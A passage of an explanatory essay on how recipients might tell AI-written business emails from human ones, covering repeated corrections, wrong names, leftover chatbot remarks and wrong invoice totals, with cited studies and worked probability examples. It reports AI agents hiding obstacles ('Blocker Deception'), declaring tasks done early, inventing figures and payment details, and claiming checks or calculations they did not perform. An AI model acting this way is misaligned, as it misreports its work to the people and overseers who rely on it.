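No real supplier received any of this, since GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. Haiku's run is also not a correction cascade, because the agent never changed its story. But as in Mona's emails, the agent acted, did not check whether the action had worked or was needed, and then acted again more urgently. These models date from 2024 and are long out of date, but "EMERGENCY" appeared again in Mona's subject lines in 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that, as late as November 2026, early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops. OpenAI thinks some of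 those testers had missed last-minute improvements.

A lost confirmation could set off the same loop in an ordinary office. An agent asks the mail service to send a cancellation. The service sends it, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent tries again. If the order sheet has changed by then, the supplier gets two cancellations with different quantities. This is an inference from how email tools work, and no documented case has turned up.

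### One name, several sessions and models

Mona wakes every 30 minutes to check its email, according to Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves*. If each waking starts a new session, Mona may have no record at 10:30 of what it did at 10:00. If the 10:00 session cancelled a bread order and left no note, Mona could find a puzzled reply from the supplier at 10:30, see an empty bread shelf and order again. Happy Mag's account of logs piling up suggests that some history does carry over, and nobody outside Andon Labs can say how often this happens.

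If repeated corrections do occur, their timing could reveal more than their text. Corrections that arrive every half hour through the night point to a scheduled program, even if they sound human. A clerk who answers email twice a day also writes in batches, but wouldn't keep to that overnight schedule.

Several models may also share one name. Fortune (2026) describes each Andon Labs business as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A supplier who writes to "Mona" doesn't know which agent will answer or what information it has.

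Luna blamed this arrangement for some of the shop's mistakes. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that its voice agent, Wren, had given customers wrong information and made promises the shop couldn't keep, such as offering to call people back when Luna can only receive calls. This explanation is plausible and fits the tea story, but a model produced it, and a model can give a plausible account of its own mistakes without a record of what caused them.

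### Apologies on demand

The reporter then pointed out that Luna had promised to call him back and hadn't. Luna answered, "You're right, and I apologize for that." It blamed itself for not briefing Wren properly and said it should have sent an email instead.

This time the complaint was presumably correct, since the reporter knew whether his phone had rung. But if Luna would have apologised just as readily for breaking a promise it never made, a cascade could happen without any memory failure. For example, a supplier might wrongly insist that the order was for 40 loaves, and the agent would apologise and confirm 40. When the café's staff complained, the agent would apologise to the supplier and change the order to 14. The supplier would then object again, and the cascade would continue even though each reply was polite and reasonable.

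The only evidence for this mechanism is one phone call, so it is the weakest of the explanations. It also seems to conflict with the finding that models stick to their earlier answers, but the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment supplied more information and did not complain. A model could easily ignore a new fact in the fourth message and still change its answer as soon as somebody says the answer is wrong.

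Some apologies directly identify the writer of the earlier message as an AI. For example, an AI agent identified itself as one when it apologised by message to Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho. Most agents sign with an ordinary name and apologise in the same words a person would use.

### A flustered clerk and a shared mailbox

The strength of a correction cascade as evidence depends on how often people produce one, and there don't seem to be any figures for that. Vending-Bench included one human, who played for five hours and did not go bankrupt. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews newer tests of agents that run shops and notes that they mainly measure how much money the agent ends up with, so they would not supply a rate for agents either.

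People can produce correction cascades too. A new employee in her second week might read the wrong line of the order sheet and email the bakery, notice the mistake and write again, get the correction wrong because she is flustered, and write a third time with "URGENT" in the subject.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cascade turns up in 1 in 200 of the orders that agents place by email, in 1 in 2,000 of those from experienced clerks, and in 1 in 200 of those from clerks in their first month. Against an experienced clerk, the likelihood ratio is 10. Against a newcomer it is 1, and the cascade is no evidence at all. If newcomers write a tenth of the human orders, then

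P(cascade | human) = 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.095%

and the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.095, or about 5.3. A supplier who started with a 10% probability of AI should move to about 37%, instead of the 53% that a ratio of 10 would justify. A small number of beginners nearly halves the strength of the evidence.

The supplier can also check whether each message acknowledges the ones before it. A flustered clerk usually remembers the email she sent ten minutes ago because she is embarrassed about it. She mentions it in her next message, and eventually she calls or her manager takes over. An AI agent that has lost the earlier email may write as if it had never existed. This is only a guess about how each would behave, and the check fails if the agent's software loads the whole thread every time, as most email software can.

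Two people who share a mailbox are harder to rule out. If the morning clerk works from the list on the wall and the afternoon clerk from the spreadsheet, the supplier should expect the same contradictions as from two sub-agents with different notes. Staff might reverse each other at the change of shift, whereas Luna's two statements about tea were minutes apart. A change of signature would be a good sign of two people, but agents can use other people's names, as Mona did in emails to the alcohol licensing department.

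A series of corrections is decent evidence of a machine only when the supplier knows that the sender is one experienced person. If a customer who has emailed the same order for six years changes it four times in one morning, they are either having a very bad day or have started using AI to handle their orders.

Putting the complete order in one message and asking for confirmation of that message alone should help, whoever is at the other end. In a smaller test on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat everything in a final message, and GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start, so a fresh email may work better than another reply in a long, confused thread.

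### Obstacles left unmentioned

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and not mention a problem it hits. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In two of the tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle blocking their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same models, covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Some of the early testers Keverenge describes also complained that the models declared tasks complete too early.

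The same behaviour could cause errors in business email, though these tests did not cover it. If a clerk at the café couldn't open the order sheet, she would probably write that the system was down and that she would confirm after lunch. An agent that leaves out the obstacle would confirm the order anyway, using whatever number seemed likely. The bakery would receive one calm, well-written email with no corrections, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake until the bread arrived.

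A supplier can't take an email thread without corrections as a sign that a person is in charge, because an agent may have had no problems to report or may have left them out. How often agents leave out problems depends partly on how firms set them up. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made such omissions substantially rarer. A firm that tells its email agent to report every problem would presumably send its suppliers more corrections than one that doesn't, even if both used the same model and made the same number of mistakes.

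## Wrong names and leftover drafting notes

Most people spot a mistake in their own name at once, and many take it as a sign that nobody wrote to them personally. Whether it also points to AI depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose Emilee Novak has replaced Marta as the bakery's clerk. The café's emails to her could go wrong in five ways:

- "Dear Emillee" misspells her name.
- "Dear Emily" replaces a rare name with a commoner one.
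- "Dear Daniel" uses another person's name. Praising the wrong bakery is the same mistake with a company.
- "Dear [First name]" leaves a placeholder unfilled.
- "Dear Emilee" is correct, but the email ends with "Let me know if you'd like a friendlier version", a drafting note intended for the sender.

### How a model reads a name

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, before a language model receives it. A tokenizer may keep Emily whole but cut Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested 12 tokenizers on 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12 tokenizers, and only 23,095 were a single token in at least one.

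Tokenizers are most likely to keep short, common names whole. Among 7,469 fairly common names, at least one tokenizer kept whole 47.2% of those associated with white voters and 17.6% of those associated with Black voters. Differences remained after Nayeem and Rafiei accounted for how common and how long the names were. They did not test whether models misspell the names that tokenizers split.

A name split into tokens could still go wrong, though. When the model writes the greeting, it could choose either "Emily" or "Emi" as the next token. Its general training makes "Emily" more likely, because far more people spell the name that way, while the email thread in the context window makes "Emi" more likely. If the training has the stronger effect, the greeting will contain a correctly spelt wrong name. "Emillee" is a less likely result, since neither the training nor the thread favours it, and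 it looks more like a person's typing error.

Tokens also explain why models have had trouble with spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that even the largest models used to state that "strawberry" has two Rs, a failure many people attribute to tokenization. But a model can copy "Emilee" without identifying its letters, by repeating the tokens "Emi" and "lee". Copying is harder if the name appears only in an address such as emileenovak@, because capital letters and neighbouring characters affect how the tokenizer splits it. The model then has to work out the name from different tokens.

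Some models are decent at spelling out their tokens. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), two small, old models, LLaMA3-8B and Amber-6.7B, did so correctly 94.41% and 58.86% of the time, respectively. They made more mistakes in later letters than in the first.

### How accurately models copy

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often models miscopy rare names in email. The closest experiments use much harder material. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat 250 long random strings formatted like encryption keys. One wrong character anywhere counted as a failure.

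| Model | Strings copied exactly |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by far the strongest model tested, failed on two of 250 strings. The others are small or cheap, but a firm that sends thousands of emails a day might well use one.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much higher Qwen3-8B, one of the small models, scored the correct next token than the closest alternative. The gap was wide for most correctly copied tokens, and errors clustered where the two scores were nearly tied. In one failure, a model changed "IPv" in the middle of a key to "Ipv" but copied everything around it correctly. A rare name that resembles a common one might produce a similar near tie, but the researchers didn't test names.

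DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse at extracting clauses from contracts, getting only 56% exactly right. Unlike writing "Dear Emilee", that task required the model to find the requested clauses, stop in the right place and preserve every heading and line break.

Copying gets harder as the material gets longer. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 models lists of numbers with 20 decimal places and asked for computer code containing every number. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all the numbers in a list of 100 in all of its roughly 200 runs, but no model did so with a list of 300.

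If a model copies each item correctly with probability q, and mistakes are independent, it copies a list of N items perfectly with probability

q × q × … × q = q^N

A model that got one number in a thousand wrong would copy a list of 100 correctly about 90% of the time (0.999^100), but it would have almost no chance of doing so 200 times in a row. So gpt-oss-120b's error rate on the short lists must have been well below one in a thousand, and those numbers were far harder to copy than a name. The failures on lists of 300 suggest that a firm risks errors if it asks a model to retype its whole customer list at once. Writing 300 separate emails with one name in each should be safer.

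A good current model should therefore rarely miscopy a name that is in its context window. If an email in late 2026 has the wrong name, it's more likely that the model was never given the right one or that other software filled in the greeting.

A wrong name may be more likely when someone asks a model to correct a text. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that models often replaced uncommon but correct wording with something more common, and sometimes did this to proper nouns. A manager who asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in her email to Emilee could get "Emily" back. The survey's examples come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama, so newer models may be better at leaving names alone.

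### Names that arrive wrong

Speech recognition can introduce an error before a language model writes anything. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems on 106 English messages and found that the systems got names right less often than other words, by up to 9.7 percentage points. The evidence is thin, since one person read all the messages, which contained only 183 name words, and the researchers come from a dictation company. But the problem is familiar, because Emily and Emilee sound the same, and a receptionist, like a dictation program, will probably write the common spelling.

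Privacy software can also misspell a customer's name, even when the language model makes no mistake. Some firms use software that replaces customers' names with tags before a document goes to an outside AI company, stores the names, and then puts them back into the model's answer. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) found that one such program had stored 30 of 1,027 Russian names wrongly, for example "Timofya" for Timofey. A check of 961 UK surnames found no errors. Russian names change their endings with grammatical case, which may have caused the errors.

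The newspaper corrections that Iwamoto and colleagues sorted show that people often get names wrong without any of this. A misspelt name, like an ordinary typo, is probably slight evidence of a human writer.

### Somebody else's name

A model can use the wrong name even when the right one is in its context window. If the café's agent loads emails from both the bakery and the dairy, it has to keep track of who said what. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested this on short sentences about two people. Most models were almost perfect on simple versions but had trouble when a single word carried information about both people, although the newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most reliable.

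In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied how agents choose between records. They tested agents using five models on 60 invented office tasks. An instruction might say "email Alex about the launch" when the contacts included more than one Alex. In tasks with similar names, agents that had to act chose the wrong person or object in 20% of runs, while agents that could stop and ask never made that mistake.

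The 20% figure is rough. It was identical for all four methods that forced the agent to act, so a few difficult tasks or one weak model may account for all the errors. The same agents never confused similar customer accounts. They also asked questions so often that the share of tasks they completed fell from 74% to 32% or less. A firm annoyed by the questions may tell its agent to guess, and the agent could then send a customer called Alex an email meant for someone else.

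An agent may also fail to find the email with the right name. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had models answer 400 questions from email archives. When the researchers padded the questions with chatter, a keyword search found the right email 28 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. When the right email was missing, the models were far more likely to answer confidently than to report that they lacked the fact. If the missing email is Emilee's introduction, the café's agent may well write to Marta.

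Better search reduced the loss from padding to 3 points, but the models sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the right email was in their input.

### Two sales campaigns

In October 2025, chiefmartec's *Close encounters with zombie martech automations and AI agents* described a case involving a wrong company name. Scott Brinker, who blogs about marketing technology, had downloaded a report from a software vendor. Within a couple of minutes, a sales representative emailed him with a well-informed opening about his work and a sensible question. Brinker thought the speed was the only sign of AI.

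He replied and got no answer. A couple of hours later the same representative sent an obvious template about something else. Another came a week later, with the name of a company that was not his.

The wrong name appeared in the old-fashioned template, while the email that seemed to be AI-written had its facts right. Brinker guesses that an AI agent wrote the first email, could not handle his reply and enrolled him in an automated sequence. A data service may then have added the wrong company to his record. He also mentions an AI hallucination as a possible cause. He couldn't see inside the vendor's systems, and nobody else can check because he does not name the vendor.

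Lilach Bullock's *Week 17 Flop* (2026) lists 16 mistakes from the marketer's attempt to leave cold email, meaning sales messages to people who hadn't asked for them, almost entirely to AI. One of her 21 mailboxes had an address in the name of Tom Parker, and the sender name on it changed from hers to his. She found out when a recipient replied, "Hey Tom." Several mailboxes also showed a stock photograph of a bearded man next to her name.

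The AI had also saved "there" as the first name of 2,766 people, so more than a thousand emails began "Hi there". The AI did cause this error, but it did so while building the contact list. Recipients couldn't notice it, because "Hi there" is a normal way to start an email.

Nine people were in two of Lilach Bullock's campaigns at once. One addressed them as past customers and the other as people she had never worked with. By her account, the AI could handle each tool separately, and the mistakes appeared between the tools. She sells help with AI implementation, so she benefits from a story about why automation needs human supervision. Still, her explanation fits the details, since the wrong sender name was a mailbox setting that better writing by the model would not have fixed.

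She now recommends sending yourself a test email from every mailbox and replying to it. That would have exposed Tom immediately.

### Unfilled placeholders

Offices were sending letters that began "Dear [First name]" long before chatbots. Mail merge software takes a fixed text and fills its blanks from a database. If the database has no entry, or the template refers to a field that doesn't exist, the blank can remain in the finished message.

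A chatbot that doesn't know the recipient's name may also leave a placeholder such as "[Name]", which a hurried user may forget to fill in. The placeholder's format is a weak clue to its source. Square brackets around ordinary words are typical of a chatbot's draft, but people who write templates by hand use them too. Curly brackets or a dollar sign around something like FIRST_NAME suggest mail merge.

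Privacy software that replaces names with tags is a newer source of these errors. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, models sometimes altered the tags, and one program with strict matching rules restored almost none of the altered ones. In one set of documents, the small model Qwen3.5 9B also made up 106 tags, including "[ORG_2]" for an organisation that the document did not name. Another small model, Gemma 4 12B, made up none in that set but some in an earlier one. If a made-up tag reaches a customer, it shows that a language model handled the text.

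### Notes and prompts left in the text

A chatbot often adds a remark for the user before or after a draft, such as an offer to shorten it. Someone who copies the whole answer without reading it through will send the remark too.

*Company Tells Applicant Not To Use AI For “Authentic” Replies* (Cates, 2026) describes a hospitality worker whose prospective employer asked her not to use AI. The company's last email to her ended with "Feel free to tweak the tone", an offer to make the message warmer, more formal or shorter, and the words "Claude Fable", the name of an Anthropic model.

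The story comes from one anonymous Reddit post, which a lifestyle website retold in July 2026. The article does not name the employer or reproduce the email. Chatbots don't usually sign their remarks, which is a small reason to doubt the story, although the person who copied the text might have also copied a label from the screen. The story is a believable example of the mistake, but it is unconfirmed.

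A prompt, the instruction a user gives the model, can also end up in an email. Good's *Company accidentally leaves hilariously tone deaf AI prompt in person's job-rejection email* describes another Reddit post, which Upworthy dates to July 2025. The rejection email in the post contained an unfilled field called "rejection_message" in double curly brackets, followed by an instruction to write a warm but generic rejection and "Make the candidate feel like they were strongly considered even if they weren't."

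Some Reddit users thought the email was a spoof. If it is real, AI may not have written any of it. The prompt appears where the model's answer should be, which suggests that the software inserted the prompt without running it. The polite sentences around it could come from an ordinary template. A leftover chatbot remark is therefore stronger evidence of AI use than a leftover prompt, which shows only that someone meant to use AI.

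In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the shooting that killed three students at Michigan State University. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reports that small print at the bottom credited a "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model" and gave a date, in the style of an academic citation. The credit was a deliberate disclosure, though it was easy to miss and looks like a leftover drafting note. An associate dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment", and she and an assistant dean stepped back from their duties in the office during an investigation.

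### How much each error reveals

A wrong name is better evidence of automated sending than of AI writing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's database has the wrong company name for 2% of its customers. AI-written emails and mail-merge templates both use the database, so 2% of each contain the error. A clerk who writes to customers she knows makes it in only 0.2% of her emails. If half of the firm's human-written messages are templates and half come from the clerk, then

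P(wrong name | human) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 1.1%

and the likelihood ratio is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8. A customer who started with a 10% probability of AI should move to only about 17%. If she knows that the firm doesn't use templates, the ratio is 10 and she should move to about 53%.

A wrong name may be a human error even if it didn't come from a database. Upworthy quotes a commenter who recalls a job rejection email that repeatedly called them Daniel. An AI may have mixed up two candidates, but someone in HR could also have reused Daniel's rejection letter and forgotten to change the name.

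A chatbot's leftover remark is much stronger evidence. If it appears in one in a thousand AI-drafted emails and one in a million others (also invented figures), the ratio is 1,000, and finding one raises a 10% starting probability to about 99%. Someone who sees only a screenshot online also has to decide whether the email is genuine. The absence of a remark is almost no evidence, because 99.9% of the AI-drafted emails in this example don't contain one.

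A leftover comment to the user probably also means that a person pasted the text. An AI agent normally passes the email body to the mail service separately from its other output, so such a comment is less likely to get in. This is an inference from how the tools work, and badly built software could still send the comment.

The recipient can't tell from any of this whether anybody checked the facts. A clerk might look up the price, write the email herself and ask a chatbot only to make it friendlier, then miss the chatbot's offer to adjust the tone in the last line. The price could still be right. Another clerk might delete the offer but send a price that the chatbot made up.

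## Confident figures that are wrong

A number in an email can be wrong for several reasons besides a chatbot making it up. A *slip* is an arithmetic mistake. A *wrong input* is an outdated or misread figure used in a correct calculation. An *invented figure* has no source, although the email may give it to the cent. The recipient can often catch a slip by redoing the calculation, but wrong inputs and invented figures usually pass that test.

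### One invoice, three mistakes

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent quotes a shop for 48 lamps at $17.35 each, less a 12% trade discount, plus 8.25% sales tax and $64 of untaxed freight. The correct total is $857.32. The agent could get it wrong by making an arithmetic mistake, by using last year's price of $16.95, or by making up a freight charge because it has no freight rate.

| Line | Correct | Slip | Old price | Invented freight |
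|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 lamps | $832.80 | $832.80 | $813.60 | $832.80 |
| Discount of 12% | −$99.94 | −$99.94 | −$97.63 | −$99.94 |
| Tax of 8.25% | $60.46 | $60.46 | $59.07 | $60.46 |
| Freight | $64.00 | $64.00 | $64.00 | $71.50 |
| Total | $857.32 | $957.32 | $839.04 | $864.82 |
| Do the lines add up? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These totals round every line to the cent. Rounding only the final figure gives $857.33, so a one-cent difference doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on bookkeeping tasks, accepts a range of answers for this reason.

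The shop's buyer can catch the error from the email alone. She adds up the four lines, gets $857.32 and sees that the stated total is $100 too high.

She can't catch the old price that way, because every line follows correctly from the one above. She needs a current price list or a recent invoice. She has little reason to look for one, since the mistake saves her $18.28 if the wholesaler has to honour it.

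The invented freight charge also adds up, and a price list may not help either, because freight can change with the carrier and the week. Only the wholesaler or the carrier can look up the real rate. Someone who searches the wholesaler's records will find the old price of $16.95 on last year's list, but won't find the $71.50 freight charge anywhere.

All this assumes that the email lists the line items. If it gives only a total, the buyer must already know the price, discount, tax rate and freight to tell whether $957.32 or $857.32 is correct.

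### How a model adds

A language model without a calculator has to produce a total one token at a time, like any other text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. Two processes run in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out only the last digit, which is 5. Together they give 95.

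When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic thinks the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

In a harder case, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. This doesn't prove there was none, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. When they hinted at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to it. An agent might do the same if a customer wrote "I make it $840, please confirm", though the experiment didn't involve invoices.

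A buyer shouldn't put much weight on a sentence like "I have double-checked this against our price list," because a model can write it without having opened the list, and she can't test whether the check happened. She can still test whether the lines of the quote add up, whoever wrote them.

When a model gets a sum wrong, it tends to get just one digit wrong. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the right answer was 833, a wrong answer was more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 20 numbers.

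Levy and Geva's explanation is that the model stores a number digit by digit. They trained simple programs to read numbers from the model's internal activity. The programs recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time, but correctly read it as a single value less than 1% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe three mid-sized models that represent numbers as a helix and add by manipulating it. Levy and Geva allow that a model may hold several representations of a number at once, so these accounts and Anthropic's rough estimate could all be right.

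On this evidence, $957.32 instead of $857.32 looks like a model's error, but a clerk who hits the wrong key or forgets to carry can produce the same total. A total of $875.32 points more towards a person, because people often swap neighbouring digits when they copy a number. Bookkeepers have long checked for swaps by testing whether the difference is a multiple of 9, as it always is after a swap. Here the difference is $18.

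### Why the guess comes with cents

An agent that has no freight rate could write that freight is to be confirmed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training pushes models towards a specific answer instead.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is correct. They prove that, roughly,

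error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The judging test contains equal numbers of true and false statements. If nothing distinguishes a true freight charge from a false one, the model misjudges about half of them, and the formula then gives an error rate close to 100% when the model writes them.

Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. A wholesaler's current freight rate presumably never appears, so a model that hasn't been given the rate has no basis for stating it.

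Later training could teach a model to admit this, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam. Bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". By the same logic, an agent would write $71.50 rather than "about $70".

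They propose telling the model how confident it has to be. With a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so it should decline.

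The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2 points, but the formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. A reader can catch this error because the paper includes the formula, just as the buyer can catch a wrong total when the email lists the line items.

A model's probabilities may also indicate its reliability better than its emails do. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but they warn that later training can weaken calibration. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Calibration helps the buyer only if the agent puts a low probability into words, such as "please check the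 freight".

Anthropic found a partial safeguard in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer questions by default, but recognising a familiar name switches this off. It declined when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown person. When it recognised a name but had no other information about the person, it sometimes made up an answer. The name of a big parcel company might have the same effect when a model writes a freight quote, although Anthropic's examples were people.

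Researchers disagree about whether invented facts can ever disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would invent nothing. Such a program can answer only a fixed set of questions, but that may be nearly enough for a wholesaler's quotes. The wholesaler's software could look up the price and the freight rate, and leave blank any figure it can't find.

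### What a calculator can't fix

Many agents can now run code. The agent writes 48 × 17.35 × 0.88 × 1.0825 + 64, a program works it out, and the result, 857.32528, goes into the context window. This should eliminate nearly all slips, as long as the agent uses the tool and copies the answer correctly.

The program doesn't correct a wrong input or a wrong formula. If the agent enters 16.95 instead of 17.35, the program returns 839.03536. An agent that charges tax on the price before the discount will get $865.57, even if the program calculates accurately.

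A calculator also cannot supply a fact that the agent never looked up. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent priced metal cubes without doing any research, sometimes below cost. For a time it also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had invented, an error they could not have caught by checking arithmetic.

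Newer models with good tools still make errors of this kind on hard tasks. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies, along with 91 tools for jobs such as reading spreadsheets and running code. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which three leading models did badly, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would get an ordinary invoice wrong.

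Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures from the three best models. None involved tool use, and most were reasoning errors. The model often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, but used the wrong basis for the final figure. In seven cases it reached a correct intermediate result but later dropped or contradicted it.

In one example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs that it paid for clients. The model wrote in its message that two balances of $0.00 agreed and several other checks passed, and it confidently concluded that the main accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees to the wrong account, and the model had never opened the document that would have shown this.

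### Why capable models still send wrong totals

The best models of 2026 prove new theorems in research mathematics, so a wrong total in an email probably doesn't mean that AI can't multiply 48 by 17.35.

Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, compared models with 12 licensed accountants on four month-end tasks simplified from *APEX-Accounting*. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They averaged about five and a half years of experience and scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and never took more than ten minutes. Some cheap and open models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, did worse than the accountants.

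The score of 37% probably understates how good the accountants were at their jobs. The tasks came from a set designed to make AI models fail, an accountant who overlooked a single number could lose much of the credit, and they had no colleagues to ask. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to get about 30%. Mercor, the company that published the study, also makes the benchmark.

How well a model performs also depends on how much a firm spends running it. When Benchek and colleagues limited each task to $1 of computing, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% overall and zero on 38.8% of the tasks. With a $50 limit, it scored 55.2%. Muse Spark 1.1, which is much cheaper to run, scored 47.2% with the $1 limit. An invoice is far easier than these tasks, but a firm that answers thousands of emails a day has good reason to choose a cheap model or restrict how much an expensive one can read.

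A cheaper model can do well when it has the right records. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, tested an open model on a small British company's quarterly return for VAT, a sales tax. The model processed 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73. Its net tax figure was within 7 pence of the one the company's staff had reached.

The test covered one return, and Kurkiewicz's company ran it on its own books. Staff had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. In most offices, someone would pick up the wrong price list during that preparation.

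If an email sent in late 2026 contains a wrong total, the most likely explanations are that the agent had no calculator, the firm used a cheap model, the price list was out of date, or an earlier email had dropped out of the context window. The buyer can't tell from the total which of these caused the error.

### Luna's profit margins

Luna, Andon Labs' shop agent, quoted several figures in its phone interview with Sherwood News. The shop was selling tungsten cubes, small blocks of very heavy metal, for $225 each. Luna said they cost $162 and put the margin at around 28%, which is right:

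(225 − 162) ÷ 225 = 63 ÷ 225 = 28%

Dividing by the cost instead would give the markup, 38.9%. People often confuse markup with margin, but Luna didn't. Still, a reader of the interview can check only the margin calculation, which would be consistent even if the $162 were wrong.

The 30% to 40% margin that Luna quoted on tea is harder to check. Luna had already retracted one claim that the shop sold tea, and the shop may still not have sold any when Luna quoted the margin.

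In the interview, only Luna mentions tea. The reporter describes the shop as selling books, candles and tungsten cubes. A copy of Andon Market's website from shortly before Mother's Day, 10 May 2026, lists art prints, books, games, candles, stationery, food, coffee and the shop's own merchandise. The food includes honey, olive oil, pistachios and chocolate, but the site lists no tea.

The website doesn't list tea, which makes it somewhat more likely that Luna was wrong again but doesn't prove it. The website also doesn't list the tungsten cubes, which the shop did sell. The interview took place a few weeks after the shop opened in mid-April, so it may be slightly later than the web page, and the shop could have started selling tea in between.

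If the shop had no tea, Luna invented the margin on it. The error was hard to spot because Luna gave a plausible range right after a correct calculation, and applied the same range to chocolate, which the shop apparently did sell. A human shopkeeper might also quote a typical margin for something she planned to stock, but she would probably mention that she didn't have it yet.

### A clerk with a spreadsheet

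A clerk with a spreadsheet can make much the same errors as an agent with a code tool. The spreadsheet multiplies correctly, but it returns $839.04 if it uses the lamp price from last year's list and $793.32 if its formula leaves out the freight row. An old price is therefore almost no evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the quote.

Barton's study comes closest to a direct comparison with people, though it looked at month-end accounts under test conditions. It shows that trained accountants can miss a number buried in a set of files, but not how often a sales clerk sends a wrong quote.

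An invented figure should be better evidence that a machine wrote the message, because few clerks who didn't know the freight rate would make up a figure like $71.50. But the buyer can't tell that the figure is invented.

Suppose, with assumed rates, that 2% of quotes contain an outdated freight charge, whoever writes them. Another 0.5% of agents' quotes and 0.05% of clerks' quotes contain an invented one. If the buyer could recognise an invented charge, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. But she knows only that the charge is wrong, so the ratio is

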